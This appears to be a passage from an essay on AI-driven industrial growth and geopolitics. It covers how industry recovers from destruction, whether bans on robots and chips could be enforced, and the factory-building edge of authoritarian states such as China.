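| Share of industry destroyed | Doublings to recover | Delay if industry doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
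| 50% | 1 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 99% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

This assumes that the fighting stops and that some of every essential industry survives, along with the knowledge to run it. A nuclear war might destroy an essential industry entirely, and the knowledge with it. The table is also relevant to Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. If a government carried out the threat and destroyed 99% of its rival's robots and factories, the rival could rebuild in about seven years unless someone prevented it.

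War could also speed up robot production, as it did fighter plane production in the Second World War. The greatest danger to Nesov's date is therefore a war in the next ten years or so, while a few irreplaceable factories still make the leading chips.

### Whether restraint would last

Binder thinks governments could slow an industrial explosion but would find it very hard to prevent one. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go to the state next door. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industry. If both gave them up, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing robots and the AI to run them. Binder thinks some country would allow them, because many have enough raw materials and the first to do so would become far richer within a few years.

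A country with 1% of the world's industry that doubled its production every year would out-produce the rest of the world combined in less than seven years, if production elsewhere stayed constant. If its first doubling took four or five years, as in Binder's model of the transition, it would need about ten years. A two-year head start over an equal rival would give it four times the rival's production, if both doubled production every year once they started.

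But those ten years would give other countries time to react, and the permissive country would need chips. Binder estimates that eight AI chips can do the thinking of about 130 workers, so 100 million robots would need about 6 million chips. That estimate is very uncertain, but a country could hardly smuggle in so many unnoticed. Astral Codex Ten points out that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries under their influence. If those governments agreed, they could cut off supplies to anyone else.

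Robots would be much harder to control than leading chips, because so many companies make robots and their parts. A ban on robots would need inspectors in workshops all over the world, whereas a ban on leading chips could start with ASML and a few chipmakers. Nesov's date depends on a thousand times more compute, so governments that wanted to prevent the expansion could concentrate on restricting chips.

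That advantage wouldn't last. Once robots had copied the chip industry in several countries, ASML would no longer be the only source of EUV machines. Better algorithms would also make dangerous work possible with fewer chips. A ban would be easiest to enforce before the industrial explosion starts, but that is also when governments would have the least evidence that they need one.

Plan A would remove much of the temptation Binder describes, since countries could have robots and rapid growth without breaking the agreement. But it would create another temptation, because with the compute of the late 2030s, a country that cheated might have superintelligence within days, and each government would know its rival could do the same.

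### Authoritarian states and industrial growth

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such a state could lose the race to general AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. They suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance.

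A government that doesn't face elections could gain an advantage by reinvesting more, since it can more easily hold down consumption. It can also override residents who object to a power line. Democracies have done both in wartime, but voters might not accept it for ten years in peacetime.

China also builds factories faster. Denain and Rivière report that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months there and at least two years in most Western countries. Suppose new capital therefore enters service after an average of half a year in China and a full year in the West. In the two-good economy, China's industry would then double every 14 months and the West's every 17. After ten years, China's would have grown about 450-fold and the West's about 150-fold, so if they had started at the same size, China's would be three times as large.

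Forethought worries that Plan A would strengthen China further. The United States' share of the world's compute would fall from about 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. China would also have access to every published algorithm. If the deal then collapsed, China's industrial strength might decide the race, and Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably leave a single dictator in charge of the world.

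One large country expanding quickly is enough for Nesov's date, so slow permits in Europe and America would matter less if China could make its own leading chips in large numbers. Until it can, China, the fastest builder of factories, depends on a supply chain that its rivals control.
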